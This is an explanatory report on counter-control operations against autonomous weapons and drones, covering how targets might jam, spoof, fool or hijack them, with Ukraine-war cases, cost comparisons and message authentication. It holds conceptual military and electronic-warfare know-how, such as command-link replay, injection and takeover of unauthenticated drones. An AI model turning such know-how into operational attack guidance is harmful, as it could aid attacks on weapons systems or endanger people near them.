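# Whether the targets of autonomous weapons can defeat or take control of them by cyber attack

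## What an autonomous weapon is and how its users control it

An autonomous weapon is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Some, such as missile-interception systems, have existed for decades, and in 2026 cheap drones that meet this definition, or come very close to it, struck a Ukrainian city. Autonomous weapons run on software, detect their surroundings with sensors and often keep a radio link to their owner, so the side under attack can try to stop them without shooting at them. A *counter-control operation* is an attempt by a weapon's target to disable, divert or seize it by acting on its software, signals or sensors. How well these operations work affects how much the weapons are worth to the states that buy them. It may also affect how two such states behave in a crisis, since relying on a weapon that the enemy might switch off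 or redirect is different from relying on an artillery shell.

### What counts as autonomous

The definition above follows the US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09. Under that policy, a weapon is autonomous if, once switched on, it can choose and attack targets with no further input from an operator. A weapon that a supervisor can override still counts if it can carry on without that supervisor, as DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) reported. The Congressional Research Service (2026), which briefs the US Congress, points out that the definition depends on what the human does and hardly at all on how technically sophisticated the weapon is.

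That definition is very broad. In *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, the philosophers Lundgren and Wood (2026) point out that it covers landmines, anti-radiation missiles (which home in on radar transmitters), and arguably a chatbot that picks out foreign civilians online and sends them propaganda. Stricter definitions have problems too. The British defence ministry used to reserve the word "autonomous" for systems "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction", which made it easy to declare that Britain had none. Lundgren and Wood keep the broad definition but add that the weapon must be a machine and must select targets "if properly functioning". The second qualification is important for cyber attack, because a weapon that an enemy has jammed or hacked may be temporarily unable to select targets, and it would be odd if it stopped being an autonomous weapon as a result.

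Usage is looser outside the specialist literature. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* says that people routinely conflate semi-autonomous, operator-supervised and lethal autonomous weapons. The legal definition is left to diplomats. Their expert group in Geneva agreed on wording for lethal autonomous weapons in 2026, and 128 countries were due to meet there in November to consider whether to negotiate a treaty, according to Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine* (2026).

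### Most drones in the war are something else

Almost all the wartime evidence on counter-control operations comes from remotely piloted drones, which don't meet the definition of an autonomous weapon. A person watches the drone's video, chooses the target and flies the drone there by radio or cable. *Defining Autonomy*, a July 2026 paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, puts the crew for a single strike by a small first-person-view drone at three to six people. Most remotely piloted drones crash or drift off course if they lose the link to their operator.

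Other drones are autonomous only in their last seconds of flight. The pilot picks the target, the software locks on to its image, and the drone steers itself the rest of the way, even if it loses its radio link. Lundgren and Wood recommend asking which functions are autonomous instead of labelling the whole machine, and they use a military list of functions: find, fix, track, target, engage, assess. A last-stage drone tracks and engages by itself a target that a human has found and chosen, whereas an autonomous weapon also chooses the target.

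In the field, it can be hard to tell whether a weapon is autonomous. A soldier quoted in *«Знайшов – уразив. Уже без оператора»*, a Radio Svoboda report by Мартищенко on Ukrainian forces, says that the pilot may not even see the target while the software detects it from a kilometre away, draws a box round it and steers the drone. If the pilot confirms the box, a human has selected the target, but if nobody does, the same drone is arguably autonomous, with no change to its hardware.

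The best-documented case of an autonomous weapon is a Russian drone of the Molniya ("Lightning") type that exploded at a gas station in Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026 and killed three people. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) describes them as the first documented civilian deaths from a Russian drone with autonomous AI targeting. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) summarizes the evidence from a New York Times investigation. About six drones flew together. They had cameras but no antennas, and none transmitted anything. They carried Nvidia Jetson Orin modules, small computers costing a few hundred dollars. The module from the strike held terrain images for keeping the drone on a programmed course, and code that showed what kinds of object it would attack. Investigators believe that an operator sent each drone towards a place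 such as a gas station, and that the software chose the exact object to hit, such as a propane tank, on the approach.

The account comes from Ukrainian officials and experts, and the wreckage that the newspaper's reporters photographed came from other drones of the type, not from the one that killed the three. Choosing a tank within a gas station that a human has already chosen is also a fairly limited form of target selection. Before the findings came out, CSIS wrote that nobody had yet fielded "true end-to-end edge autonomy" and that Russia's V2U drone was the closest, although the same paper later describes Russia as "already fielding fully autonomous systems". CSIS's standard is higher than the directive's because it requires a machine to take a goal and plan its own route to it. The Molniya followed a programmed course, so it would not meet CSIS's standard, but it probably meets the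 directive's.

The wartime evidence applies to autonomous weapons to different degrees, depending on which part of the drone the defender attacked. Results from jamming pilots' radio links apply least, because an autonomous weapon may have no link, or may need one only so that its owner can call it back. Results on satellite navigation apply to any weapon that steers by satellite, whether a person or software picks the target. Results on last-stage software apply best, because autonomous weapons use much the same kind of cameras and recognition programs. Autonomous weapons are probably easier to fool with decoys, though, because a decoy has to fool only the software, whereas with a last-stage drone it has to fool the pilot first.

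### From design to impact

Users begin to control an autonomous weapon long before they launch it. One example is a loitering munition, a small aircraft with a warhead that circles over an area until it finds a target, then dives on it and destroys itself. Some of the detail here comes from wreckage of the Molniya, a closely related weapon.

The chain starts with **software and training data**. Much of the weapon comes from civilian suppliers. *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry, 2026) notes that Nvidia does not sell the Molniya's computer in Russia, but resale markets offer it. *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (Vignard, 2017), a paper for the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, treats every commercial component as a possible way in, whether through a planted back door or an ordinary coding mistake. The recognition software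 is another way in, because it learns what a tank or a radar looks like from example images, and anyone who can tamper with those images can change what the weapon will attack. All weapons of a class run the same code, so they also share its flaws. The first version of the American directive, in 2012, already listed enemy cyber attack and infiltration into industry among the causes of weapon failure, as the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) reported at the time.

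Before launch, the crew load a **mission file** that sets the route, the area to search and the kinds of target to look for. An adversary who alters the file changes the weapon's orders, and even reading it is useful. Katola (2026), in *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three*, reports that the module in the Molniya drone was unencrypted and its object-recognition code still readable. Some of these drones failed to explode and came down largely intact, so the enemy could recover their software. An adversary who knows which shapes the program looks for has a better idea of what to hide and what to imitate.

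Once the munition is in the air, the **command link**, if it has one, carries orders to it and data back. This link is the obvious place to attack a piloted drone, and the RAND study *How to Analyze the Cyber Threat from Drones* (Best, Schmid and colleagues, 2020) lists controllers and control signals as points of access for an intruder. A designer can close that route by leaving the radio out, as the Molniya's did, but then nobody can call the drone back or check on it. Vignard asks how the operators of a weapon out of contact would know that it was working correctly and that no one had compromised it. The risk is greater for a weapon that loiters for a long time, because an adversary has longer to find a flaw and the owner may be unable to repair it remotely.

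The munition also has to determine its position. **Navigation** may depend on satellite signals, on instruments that measure the aircraft's own motion, or on a camera that compares the ground below with stored pictures. Interference with satellite signals does not affect a weapon that navigates by matching pictures, according to *Автономна далекобійна зброя РФ*, a Ukrainian study of Russian long-range weapons by Molfar Intelligence Institute and AIN. American Tomahawk cruise missiles already matched pictures in the 1980s, but an ordinary camera and a cheap computer can now do the same.

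Over the search area, the weapon depends on its **sensors and target recognition**. A camera, heat sensor or radar feeds a program that separates targets from everything else. Vignard describes how an adversary can make the program misclassify an object by altering it too slightly for a person to notice. The standard example is a road sign that a driverless car misreads. An object, image or signal built to do this is called an *adversarial input*. It is nearly the only attack that can still work during the dive, when no order could arrive in time and the route no longer matters.

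Attackers could also target software outside the weapon itself that merges sensor feeds, assigns targets and directs many drones at once. An intrusion there could affect a whole force, whereas jamming affects only the drones within range. CSIS argues that the definition of an autonomous weapon should include this software, because the decision to strike will increasingly be made there. In June 2026 the White House ordered an update of Directive 3000.09 within 90 days, and CSIS wants the new version to cover such software.

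### Defeat, divert, seize

"Hacked" is a poor word for what happens when a counter-control operation works, because it covers outcomes of very different value to the target.

To *defeat* a weapon is to make it fail in its mission, as when a piloted drone loses its signal and drops into a field. To *divert* it is to make it go or strike elsewhere by feeding it false information, without being able to command it. A defender who diverts a drone may have little control over where it comes down. To *seize* it is to give it orders that it accepts as its own side's, so that it lands, turns back or attacks as the defender wishes. Diverting or seizing a weapon normally defeats it too, but many weapons are defeated without being diverted or seized.

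The points along the chain differ in what they offer:

| Point of control | When a target can reach it | What success there can bring |
|---|---|---|
| Software and training data | Before launch, possibly years before | Defeat or diversion; seizure if the attacker has left a hidden way in |
| Mission file | Before launch | Defeat, or seizure, since the file is itself a set of orders |
| Command link | In flight | Defeat by jamming; seizure by forged orders |
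| Navigation | In flight | Defeat by jamming; diversion by false signals |
| Sensors and target recognition | In flight, up to impact | Defeat if the weapon finds nothing; diversion if it strikes a decoy |

The middle row is empty for a weapon with no radio, such as the Molniya. To take control of one, an adversary would in practice have to reach its software or mission file before takeoff. Once it was in flight, the adversary could only defeat or divert it.

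### Where cyber operations meet electronic warfare

*Jamming* means covering a signal with noise so that the receiver cannot use it. *Spoofing* means sending a counterfeit signal that the receiver takes for the real one. Armed forces usually classify both as electronic warfare, separately from cyber operations, which work on code and data. Cyber operations often rely on an *exploit*, a method or program that uses a flaw to make a system do what its owner did not intend. The literature makes the same distinction. Vignard excludes electronic warfare from the UNIDIR paper but accepts that jamming is a possible countermeasure.

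The Defense Science Board (2020), a committee that advises the Pentagon, defines *counter-autonomy* broadly, as any means of making an autonomous system fail in its intended mission. These include physical destruction, confusing the sensors, poisoning the data, cyber attack, and persuading the human operators to stop trusting the machine. The Board calls efforts to defeat counter-autonomy "counter-counter autonomy". It also defines autonomous systems broadly, as those that can act under "delegated and bounded authority", and holds that wherever designers introduce autonomy, an adversary has a chance to attack it.

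Lundgren and Wood note that many jamming and spoofing attacks deny a capacity, such as navigation, across an area without singling out any one machine, whereas some cyber attacks target the logic of the code. Jamming requires very little knowledge of the weapon's software, while an exploit depends on a particular flaw in a particular program and may be useless against the next model. Spoofing has features of both electronic warfare and cyber attack, since it travels by radio but works only if software accepts false data as true. Vignard's paper excludes electronic warfare but still covers some of it, because its list of cyber operations against autonomous weapons includes spoofed sensors and corrupted data streams.

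The label makes no difference to a target trying to survive. Tampering with the weapon's code is a counter-control operation, and so are jamming and spoofing when they act on the weapon's control. Shooting the weapon down is counter-autonomy as the Board defines it, but it does not interfere with the weapon's control and raises separate questions about guns, interceptors and their cost.

### Who the targets are

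States with cyber forces can in principle attack every point in the chain, including suppliers, though attacking suppliers is slow and secret work. These states are also likely to own autonomous weapons. Ukrainian specialists took the Molniya apart, and former defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov has said that Ukraine is testing drones that select their own targets in Russian-annexed Crimea. Each side in that war therefore has reason to study both how to attack such weapons and how to protect them.

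Weaker states and armed groups have fewer ways to carry out a cyber attack on an autonomous weapon. Vignard describes a growing market in exploits and stresses that software, once written, costs almost nothing to copy, so a buyer doesn't need the skill to find a flaw. This may not help much against a weapon, because exploits for sale are mostly useful against software that many people run, not military programs that few outsiders have ever seen. Weapons assembled from commercial parts are more exposed, and poorer combatants are likely to face or build weapons of this kind.

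Civilians can do almost nothing to the weapon themselves. The attack at Zaporizhzhia on 6 July killed a 19-year-old university student and two men aged 41 and 48, and only Ukraine's armed forces could have carried out a counter-control operation on their behalf. Those forces knew something about the design, because Ukraine had already found similar wreckage with a camera and a small computer but no antenna.

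## What a target gains from a cyber attack on the weapon

Armed forces that face an autonomous weapon can usually try to shoot it down, so a cyber attack is worthwhile only if it costs less or achieves something that shooting cannot. It might achieve more by taking over the weapon. The defence analyst Paul Scharre argued in 2015, in Defense One's *Keeping Killer Robots on a Tight Leash*, that autonomy could make a weapon easier to take over.

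### Why autonomy might make a weapon easier to seize

Scharre compares what hackers could do with three kinds of aircraft. If they found a flaw in a modern fighter, they might keep it on the ground, but they would struggle to take control of it from the pilot in the cockpit. A remotely piloted drone has nobody on board to resist them, but they would have to reproduce its operator's controls to fly it. An autonomous aircraft flies and attacks by itself, so they could redirect it just by changing its high-level orders, such as which area to search.

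Changing the search area of an autonomous weapon might take one short message. Stealing a piloted drone in mid-flight would take much more effort, because until the drone lands or hits something, the thief needs its video, an unbroken connection and a person who can fly that model. A small team could also send the same message to many autonomous weapons, whereas each stolen piloted drone would need its own pilot.

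The owner may also be slow to notice the attack. A pilot whose drone stops obeying knows at once that something is wrong, but people who supervise machine-learning systems get used to surprises, as Vignard observes, because an unexpected move is sometimes a clever solution. For them, an odd manoeuvre is therefore weaker evidence of an intruder.

The philosopher Klincewicz (2015), in *Autonomous Weapons Systems, the Frame Problem and Computer Security*, gives a reason to think that hackers would be able to get into an autonomous weapon. A weapon that obeys the laws of war would have to pick out the facts that matter in a scene, such as the presence of a hospital next to an enemy convoy, without working through all the facts that don't. Philosophers call this the frame problem, and Klincewicz expects any solution to need enormously complex software. Complex programs contain more bugs, and hackers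 can exploit some of them. So the better a weapon is at sparing civilians, the easier it may be to hijack. Klincewicz finds the same conflict in the 2012 version of Directive 3000.09, which told designers both to minimize failures that lead to unintended attacks and to protect weapons against tampering.

Software complexity correlates strongly with bugs, but designers don't have to build anything as complex as the software Klincewicz has in mind. The Molniya's object-recognition code is much simpler. If he is right, an owner who cares less about sparing civilians can use simpler software and has less to fear from hackers.

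### A weapon with no way in

An attacker can exploit a bug only if they can reach it. Klincewicz concedes that a weapon cut off from all communication would be difficult or impossible to hijack, however many bugs it had. But he thinks this isolation has serious drawbacks. The owner would have a fire-and-forget weapon, like an artillery shell that picks its own target, and it would suit only predictable places such as a desert or open water. Russia has since sent drones without antennas against a city, so at least one owner has found the drawbacks acceptable.

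Scharre's argument is therefore incomplete. Autonomy increases what an intruder could do with a weapon, but it also lets the designer remove the radio the intruder would have used to get in, which a remotely piloted drone needs to stay linked to its operator.

What a target can gain then depends largely on whether the owner keeps a *recall link*, a channel through which the owner can stop, redirect or destroy a weapon after launch. Owners have good reasons to want one, since targets move and ceasefires happen. But a link that can redirect the weapon carries the kind of high-level order that Scharre had in mind, so it exposes the weapon to the attack he described if the attacker can pass off a forged order as genuine. The link also doesn't guarantee that the owner can stop a hijacked weapon. Scharre warns that a software "kill switch" works only while the connection holds and the weapon still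 responds to commands, and a competent hijacker would try to cut the connection and make the weapon ignore the owner's commands.

If the weapon has no link, as with the Molniya, an attacker can seize it only before launch. The attacker may still be able to divert it in flight because, as Klincewicz notes, even a sealed weapon might need satellite positioning.

### What success is worth

The most obvious gain is that when a cyber attack crashes a drone by making its software fail, the defender keeps the missile it would otherwise have used to shoot the drone down. When stocks are low, that missile is worth more than its purchase price, because the defender may be unable to buy another in time.

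A target might also capture a machine to study. The United States lost an RQ-170 stealth drone over Iran in 2011, and Klincewicz, writing four years later, treated the cause as unknown and hacking by a foreign intelligence service as one possibility. An intact stealth aircraft is worth much more to a captor than an intact Molniya, and Ukraine has recovered duds without hacking. Capture is therefore a reason to attack expensive, reusable aircraft, but a weak reason to attack cheap one-way drones.

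Most dramatically, a target might turn the weapon on its owner. Vignard imagines an adversary who subverts an autonomous weapon so that it attacks civilians, critical infrastructure or the forces that deployed it. Scharre describes a hacked weapon that keeps attacking until it runs out of ammunition or somebody destroys it, and fears "mass fratricide" if the same thing happens to many weapons together. Both scenarios are hypothetical. The real case Scharre cites was an accident in 2003, when an American Patriot air defence system shot down two friendly aircraft and killed their pilots. The operators had physical access to the Patriot and could disable it before it did so again, which nobody could do with a drone in the air.

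The harm a hijacked weapon can do to its owner depends on the type of weapon. A loitering munition can explode only once, and by the time it reaches the defender's territory it may lack the fuel to fly back. A defender who took control of it then could probably not use it where it would hurt the owner most. An air defence battery or an armed ground vehicle would be far more dangerous under enemy control, because it sits among its owner's forces and can fire repeatedly.

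The owner's loss of trust could matter more than the physical damage. After an attack of the kind Vignard imagines, the owner might "ground" a whole class of weapons while investigators worked out whether the cause was a malfunction, a human error or an adversary. One successful attack would then keep many weapons out of the fight. The owner might even ground them after an ordinary accident if investigators could not rule out an attack. Grounding is more plausible in peacetime than in a long war. A state that loses dozens of cheap drones a night to gunfire would probably accept losing a few more to hackers, unless some of the hacked drones hit its own troops.

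Doubts about autonomous weapons can harm their owner before anyone attacks them. Lennart Maschmeyer, a political scientist at ETH Zurich, argues in *Subverting Skynet* (2022) that commanders cannot be certain whether the weapons will win a war for them or become a liability. He found no technical fix available at the time. He proposes counterintelligence against would-be saboteurs and a force in which humans stay strong enough to overpower weapons that go rogue. Both remedies cost money and give up some of the advantage that made the weapons attractive, so a target with a reputation for hacking may gain a little without attacking.

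A target cannot collect all of these gains at once. If it wants to keep saving interceptors, it is better off if the owner blames the failures on chance or faulty wiring. The owner will ground the whole class of weapons only if it is alarmed, and then it will also look for the flaw and repair it.

### An invented price comparison

These numbers are invented to illustrate the costs. Suppose an exploit costs $5 million to develop and nothing to reuse, and defeats the weapon in half of all attempts. An interceptor costs $50,000 and hits 80% of the time.

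Shooting down one weapon with an interceptor costs $62,500 on average ($50,000 ÷ 0.8). The exploit's cost per weapon defeated falls as the defender uses it more. After 10 attempts it has defeated about five weapons, at $1 million each. After 160 attempts it has defeated about 80, at $62,500 each, the same as the interceptor. The exploit is cheaper only if the defender uses it more than 160 times.

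The break-even point moves a great deal with the price of the interceptor:

| Price of one interceptor | Average cost per weapon shot down | Attempts at which the exploit costs the same |
|---|---|---|
| $5,000 | $6,250 | 1,600 |
| $50,000 | $62,500 | 160 |
| $2 million | $2.5 million | 4 |

A defender with cheap interceptors therefore has little financial reason to buy exploits, while one that fires $2 million missiles at drones has a very good reason. Half of the weapons survive the exploit, so the defender still needs interceptors, but this does not change the break-even point. Each success saves an average of $62,500 in interceptors, so the defender recovers the $5 million after 80 successes.

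Early discovery of the flaw changes the result much more. If the owner repairs it after 40 attempts, the exploit has defeated about 20 weapons at a cost of $250,000 each, four times the cost of shooting them down. Exploits generally lose their value over time, so a defender cannot count on reaching the 160th attempt.

"Half of all attempts" can also mean two things. Each attempt might have an independent, even chance of success, so about half of a large number would succeed. Or the exploit might work on every weapon of the type or on none, depending on whether its developers understood the software correctly. The average success rate is the same, but in the second case the defender has an even chance of spending $5 million on an exploit that doesn't work, and may not find out until the drones arrive.

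The comparison leaves out capturing weapons, turning them against their owner and making the owner lose trust in them, because interceptors do none of these. Lost trust alone could change the result. If one successful cyber attack led the owner to ground 80 weapons that the defender would otherwise have had to shoot down, the savings on interceptors would cover the whole $5 million.

### The case against trying

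Attackers face obstacles besides money. Maschmeyer argues in *The Subversive Trilemma* (2021) that cyber operations usually achieve much less than their advocates expect, because they rely on secretly exploiting somebody else's system. The attacker has to find a flaw, get in unnoticed and stay hidden until the attack. A victim who discovers the intrusion can delete the malicious code and repair the flaw, which typically ends the operation.

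Maschmeyer's *subversive trilemma* is a trade-off between speed, intensity and control. Speed is how soon the attack takes effect after work on it begins. Intensity is how severe the effect is and how many machines it reaches. Control is how well the attacker can direct the system they have entered and what happens as a result. Improving one tends to worsen the other two. Attackers who hurry have less time to study the system, so they make mistakes. If they attack more machines, more victims have a chance to notice. Precise control takes long preparation and usually means sparing some machines the attackers could have hit.

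He tested the idea on five Russian cyber operations against Ukraine between 2014 and 2017. They took between three and 31 months, compared with five years of development for Stuxnet, the program that sabotaged Iranian uranium centrifuges. In December 2015, after 19 months of work, hackers cut off electricity to 230,000 people, but the power companies restored it within six hours by switching to manual control. A year later the same group attacked the grid in Kyiv with more advanced malware that could in theory have damaged equipment. That part of the attack failed because the hackers had overlooked how the control system handled network addresses, and the power was back in 75 minutes. Only NotPetya, a data-destroying program released in 2017, had a significant strategic effect, and its creators lost control of its spread.

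None of these targets was a weapon, and a weapon may be easier to attack in some ways and harder in others. Effects that Maschmeyer counts as negligible could be all that a weapon's target needs. A six-hour power cut does little to a country, but a loitering munition that loses its guidance for a few seconds during its dive may miss and be unable to try again. Preparation may also be easier, because Ukrainian engineers can take a recovered drone apart in their own workshop for as long as they like, whereas the Russian hackers had to learn unnoticed how a power grid worked. Access is much harder, though. A power company stays connected for years, while a drone may be within reach for only minutes or have no link at all, and an attacker who fails has little chance to try again.

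Jason Healey, a Columbia University researcher who has worked on cyber policy in the White House, accepted the trade-off but disputed how much follows from it. In *Cyber Operations and Maschmeyer's "Subversion Trilemma"* (2022), he pointed out that ordinary military operations involve the same compromises, which American bomber commanders in the Second World War would have recognized. In *The Subversive Trilemma in Cyber Conflict and Beyond* (2022), Maschmeyer answered that an exploit stops working once the victim discovers and repairs the flaw it uses, whereas a bomb is just as destructive after the victim learns of it. Maschmeyer's argument is stronger, because although drone makers can also adapt to interceptors, no software update can protect a drone from a direct hit.

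Healey's point about scale is harder to dismiss. He argues that attacks on many victims at once have far more potential than the single engagements that researchers tend to study, and cites the Russian intrusion into the software company SolarWinds, which exposed 18,000 organizations. Computer worms spread quickly because nearly all computers have the same weaknesses, and autonomous weapons of one class also share flaws. Maschmeyer replies that attackers have less control as scale grows. How much this matters to a target depends on its aim. A target that only wants a hundred drones to fail needs little control over how they fail, as long as they don't fall on anything valuable, but one that wants to send them back at their owner needs precise control over all of them. The trilemma is therefore a much better argument against trying to take control of weapons than against trying to defeat them.

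The two also disagree about secrecy. Healey would add it as a fourth quantity that attackers trade against the others, while Maschmeyer treats it as a precondition for any such operation. Healey's version fits this case better, because a target may give up secrecy to frighten the owner into grounding its weapons.

Of the cases Healey and Maschmeyer discuss, those closest to attacks on actual weapons involve air defence. Healey mentions Nitro Zeus, an American plan to disrupt Iran's air defences before a larger attack, and an apparent Israeli operation of the same kind against Syria. Maschmeyer replies that the United States never carried out Nitro Zeus, so nobody knows whether it would have worked, and that Israel may have overpowered the Syrian radars electronically instead of hacking them. AI tools have become much better at finding software flaws since the two wrote in 2022. That probably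 weakens Maschmeyer's point about speed, since finding the flaw is part of the delay, but it does less to solve the problem of control.

His argument is also limited to secret exploitation. Jamming does not need to be secret, because a pilot who knows the enemy is jamming the link still loses the drone. The trilemma is therefore a reason to doubt exploits, but it hardly applies to cruder counter-control operations.

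### Who can afford which attack

Maschmeyer concludes that cyber operations work best in "long-term, low-stakes competition between adversaries" and become less attractive as the goal becomes more urgent. The defenders of a city with a loitering munition overhead have a few minutes to stop it, so they can use an exploit only if somebody prepared one earlier.

Large states with established intelligence services can do that, since they have the years of peacetime that a careful operation takes. They are also the only targets with a realistic chance of seizing a sealed weapon. But they have to guess which weapons they will face, and may spend the $5 million in the example on a model that the enemy replaces before war starts.

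A state already under sustained attack has less time but better information, because it knows which drones are coming and can collect the wreckage. If the enemy sends hundreds of the same type each month, the state will soon pass 160 attempts. Ukraine is roughly in this position. A smaller state that expects a handful of advanced weapons would pay the full price of an exploit for a few uses, so unless its interceptors are very expensive, it should spend the money on interceptors, jammers and decoys. An ally that faces the same weapon could share an exploit with it and split the cost, but more people would then know about the flaw, and one of them might reveal it.

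Armed groups can sometimes exploit a careless design. Militants in Iraq regularly intercepted and recorded the video from American Predator drones, which Klincewicz cites as evidence that military drones are insecure. The video could help anyone trying to hide from the drones, but the militants did not control, divert or bring down the aircraft. They could not intercept video from an autonomous weapon that transmits nothing.

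## Attacks on the radio and satellite command link

A command link carries orders to the weapon and returns video and readings, such as position and remaining fuel, to the owner. A remotely piloted drone needs both the orders and the returned data for almost the whole flight, but the link used to recall an autonomous weapon can stay silent for most of its flight. An attacker therefore has less traffic to study on a recall link and fewer moments when interference would matter.

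The operator may connect to the weapon directly by radio, or through relays, a satellite or a cable. A fibre-optic cable gives off no signal to jam, and Vivdych (2026) reports in *20% to 70%* that drones trailing one now make up 70% of those used by Ukraine's National Guard. The other links send signals through the air, where the target can reach them.

### From listening to takeover

The easiest attack is to intercept what the drone transmits. *Tiny Ukrainian receiver intercepts Russian drone feeds in real time* (Livingstone, 2026) describes a pocket-sized device that shows Ukrainian drone crews the live video from Russian drones. *Новий кишеньковий гаджет України* (InternetUA, 2026) explains that the device works because many of these drones send their video openly, so a unit on the ground can see where a drone is heading and what its pilot is aiming at. Iraqi militants exploited the same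 weakness when they recorded video from Predator drones. Serhii Beskrestnov, a radio specialist known as "Flash" who advises the Ukrainian president, warns that a switch to digital video could stop such receivers from picking up the feeds, and that soldiers who trust a detector too much may die as a result.

Jamming requires little more knowledge than listening, but much more power. It is almost as old as military radio. A survey by Yu, Kolotylo and colleagues (2025), *Electronic Warfare Cyberattacks, Countermeasures and Modern Defensive Strategies of UAV Avionics*, traces its first use in combat to 1905, when a Russian operator transmitted over the signals that the Japanese navy was using to correct its gunfire.

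The defender usually has the advantage in jamming because its jammer is closer to the drone than the operator is, and a radio signal in open air weakens with the square of the distance. If the operator is 20 km from the drone and a jammer of equal power is 2 km away, the jammer's signal is 100 times stronger at the drone (20 ÷ 2, squared). If the attacker puts a relay of the same power 3 km from the drone, the jammer's signal is only 2.25 times stronger than the relay's.

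The remaining attacks add false orders to the link. In a *replay*, the attacker records a genuine order and sends it again later. In an *injection*, the attacker composes a new order in the format the weapon accepts. A full takeover also shuts out the owner, so the weapon receives orders only from the attacker.

| Attack | What the attacker needs | Best result for the attacker | Main protection |
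|---|---|---|---|
| Listening | A receiver that can decode the signal | Warning of where the weapon is going | Encryption |
| Jamming | Enough power, close enough to the weapon | Defeat, if the weapon depends on the link | A link that is harder to drown out, or no need for one |
| Replay | A recording of a genuine order | The weapon repeats an old order | Authentication with numbered messages |
| Injection | The message format, and the key if there is one | The weapon obeys a forged order | Authentication |
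| Takeover | The same, plus a way to shut out the owner | Seizure | Authentication |

### What authentication stops

Message authentication lets a weapon check that an order came from someone who holds a secret key. The crew load the key into the weapon before launch and keep a copy. To send an order, the owner's equipment calculates a short string called a tag from the order, a running number and the key, then transmits the order, number and tag together. The weapon repeats the calculation with its own copy of the key and obeys only if it gets the same tag.

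An attacker who changes the order needs a new tag, and cannot calculate it without the key. A replayed order has a correct tag but an old number, so the weapon ignores it. Guessing is very unlikely to work if the tag is long enough. An attacker who could try 1,000 tags a second for an hour would make 3.6 million guesses. The chance of success would be about 1 in 1,200 with a 32-bit tag, which has about 4.3 billion possible values, and about 1 in 5 trillion with a 64-bit tag.

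Authentication lets a weapon reject false orders, but it doesn't help against jamming. The noise keeps genuine orders from arriving in readable form, so the weapon has nothing to check.

Encryption hides what a message contains, but some methods let an attacker alter a message without being able to read it, so a weapon may still accept a tampered order if its link is encrypted but not authenticated. Neither technique conceals the fact that a weapon is transmitting, and both depend on keeping the key secret. If every weapon of a class carried the same key, an enemy who extracted it from one dud could forge orders to all the others.

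The calculation itself could also prove weak. On 5 December 2026 the AI companies Anthropic and OpenAI published a *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*. The companies had told the US government about weaknesses they had found, which they say pose no immediate threat to the public. They have restricted access to the findings and are adding safeguards against the use of their models to develop new attacks.

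While the findings remain restricted, outsiders cannot tell which links, if any, they affect, so it does not follow that anyone can now forge orders to weapons. Much of the cryptography on the internet lets strangers agree on a key, and it uses different mathematics from the tags that authenticate orders. A weapon and its owner can share a key before launch. A flaw in the methods for strangers would not affect a link that uses such a key, but a flaw in the functions that produce tags might. Even an attacker who knew of a relevant flaw would have to reach the weapon by radio and know its message format.

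The statement gives owners a reason to make sure they can replace the algorithms in their weapons. A missile may sit in a depot for 20 years, and changing an algorithm built into its hardware may be slow and expensive. But an owner of cheap drones can put the new algorithm into next month's batch.

### Takeover in the laboratory and at the front

The clearest published demonstration of a takeover is *Exploring Jamming and Hijacking Attacks for Micro Aerial Drones* (2024). Mekdad, Acar and colleagues used cheap equipment that anyone can buy to attack a Crazyflie, a palm-sized quadcopter popular with researchers. They jammed the radio link until the drone lost contact with its ground station, then connected to it themselves. The drone's protocol did not require authentication, so the drone could not distinguish an intruder from a legitimate user.

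The result depended on the drone's flight mode. Under manual control, the drone held its last command and hovered after losing the link, and the researchers then took complete control. In what they call autonomous mode, it crashed. They could bring it down in an area they chose, but they could not fly it. Jamming alone also made the drone hover under manual control and crash in autonomous mode. The researchers attribute the crashes to the lack of a safe mode.

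The experiment provides little evidence about whether autonomy protects a weapon from seizure, because the "autonomous" drone still received its commands by radio, from a program on the ground instead of a person. There is no reason to expect a weapon that carries its own program to crash when the link fails. The experiment does show that a link without authentication is open to anyone who knows its protocol.

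Several companies sell counter-drone systems that take over hobby drones by imitating their controllers and then land them in a safe place. Police forces use these systems around airports and public events, where a falling or exploding drone could hurt people. The method suits hobby drones because a few manufacturers sell millions of identical ones, so developers have plenty of time to study each model. Developers don't have that opportunity with a military drone that uses an unfamiliar protocol.

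D-JACK, a Ukrainian device made by the company Contra-drone, is an attempt to use the technique at the front. Компьютерное Обозрение's *Новий український пристрій D-JACK вимикає ворожі дрони на підльоті* reported in August 2026 that the device picks up the signal from an enemy pilot's controller, inserts itself into the data exchange, then breaks the connection and forces the drone to shut down in the air. Its stated range is up to 1 km for a protected zone and about 3 km at most. It uses very little power because it doesn't have to drown out the enemy signal, and it costs $2,300. A Ukrainian drone can carry a 200-gram version for protection from interceptors.

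D-JACK works mainly against first-person-view drones with analogue signals, although "analogue" usually describes the video on such drones and the control signal is often digital. At a demonstration in July, the device detected controllers that use the ELRS control protocol and targeted them individually, according to InternetUA's *Peace Duck і Yell Duck* (2026). ELRS is open source, so people who build devices to interfere with it can read how it works.

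D-JACK is described as cutting drones off rather than flying them elsewhere, so it uses some of the methods of a takeover to achieve a defeat. That is enough for a soldier in a trench. The Ukrainian defence ministry had not adopted the device by August, although soldiers were already trying it at the front, and the performance figures come from the maker. The main risk is that Russia will change its protocols, which would stop D-JACK working until its developers updated it. An ordinary jammer also needs adjusting when the enemy moves to another frequency band, but the adjustment doesn't require knowledge of the new protocol.

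Takeover therefore works best where designers have left out authentication, often for practical reasons. Mekdad and colleagues point out that very small drones have little capacity to spare for security. Builders of cheap attack drones also want parts from different suppliers to work together, and may not mind losing some drones to hackers.

### The jamming network over Kyiv

The largest recent test of jamming involved long-range Russian Shahed-family drones, which Russia originally fired at fixed coordinates. Operators in Russia can now watch video from some of them and steer them into buildings in Kyiv. Moroziuk (2026) explains in *'Very difficult to defeat'* that they do this with *mesh* radio, in which each drone relays signals for the others. The chain starts at ground stations near the front line or the Russian and Belarusian borders, and drones extend it deeper into Ukraine. Michael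 Bohnert of RAND compares it to a bucket brigade with three or four parallel lines, where people can also pass buckets between lines.

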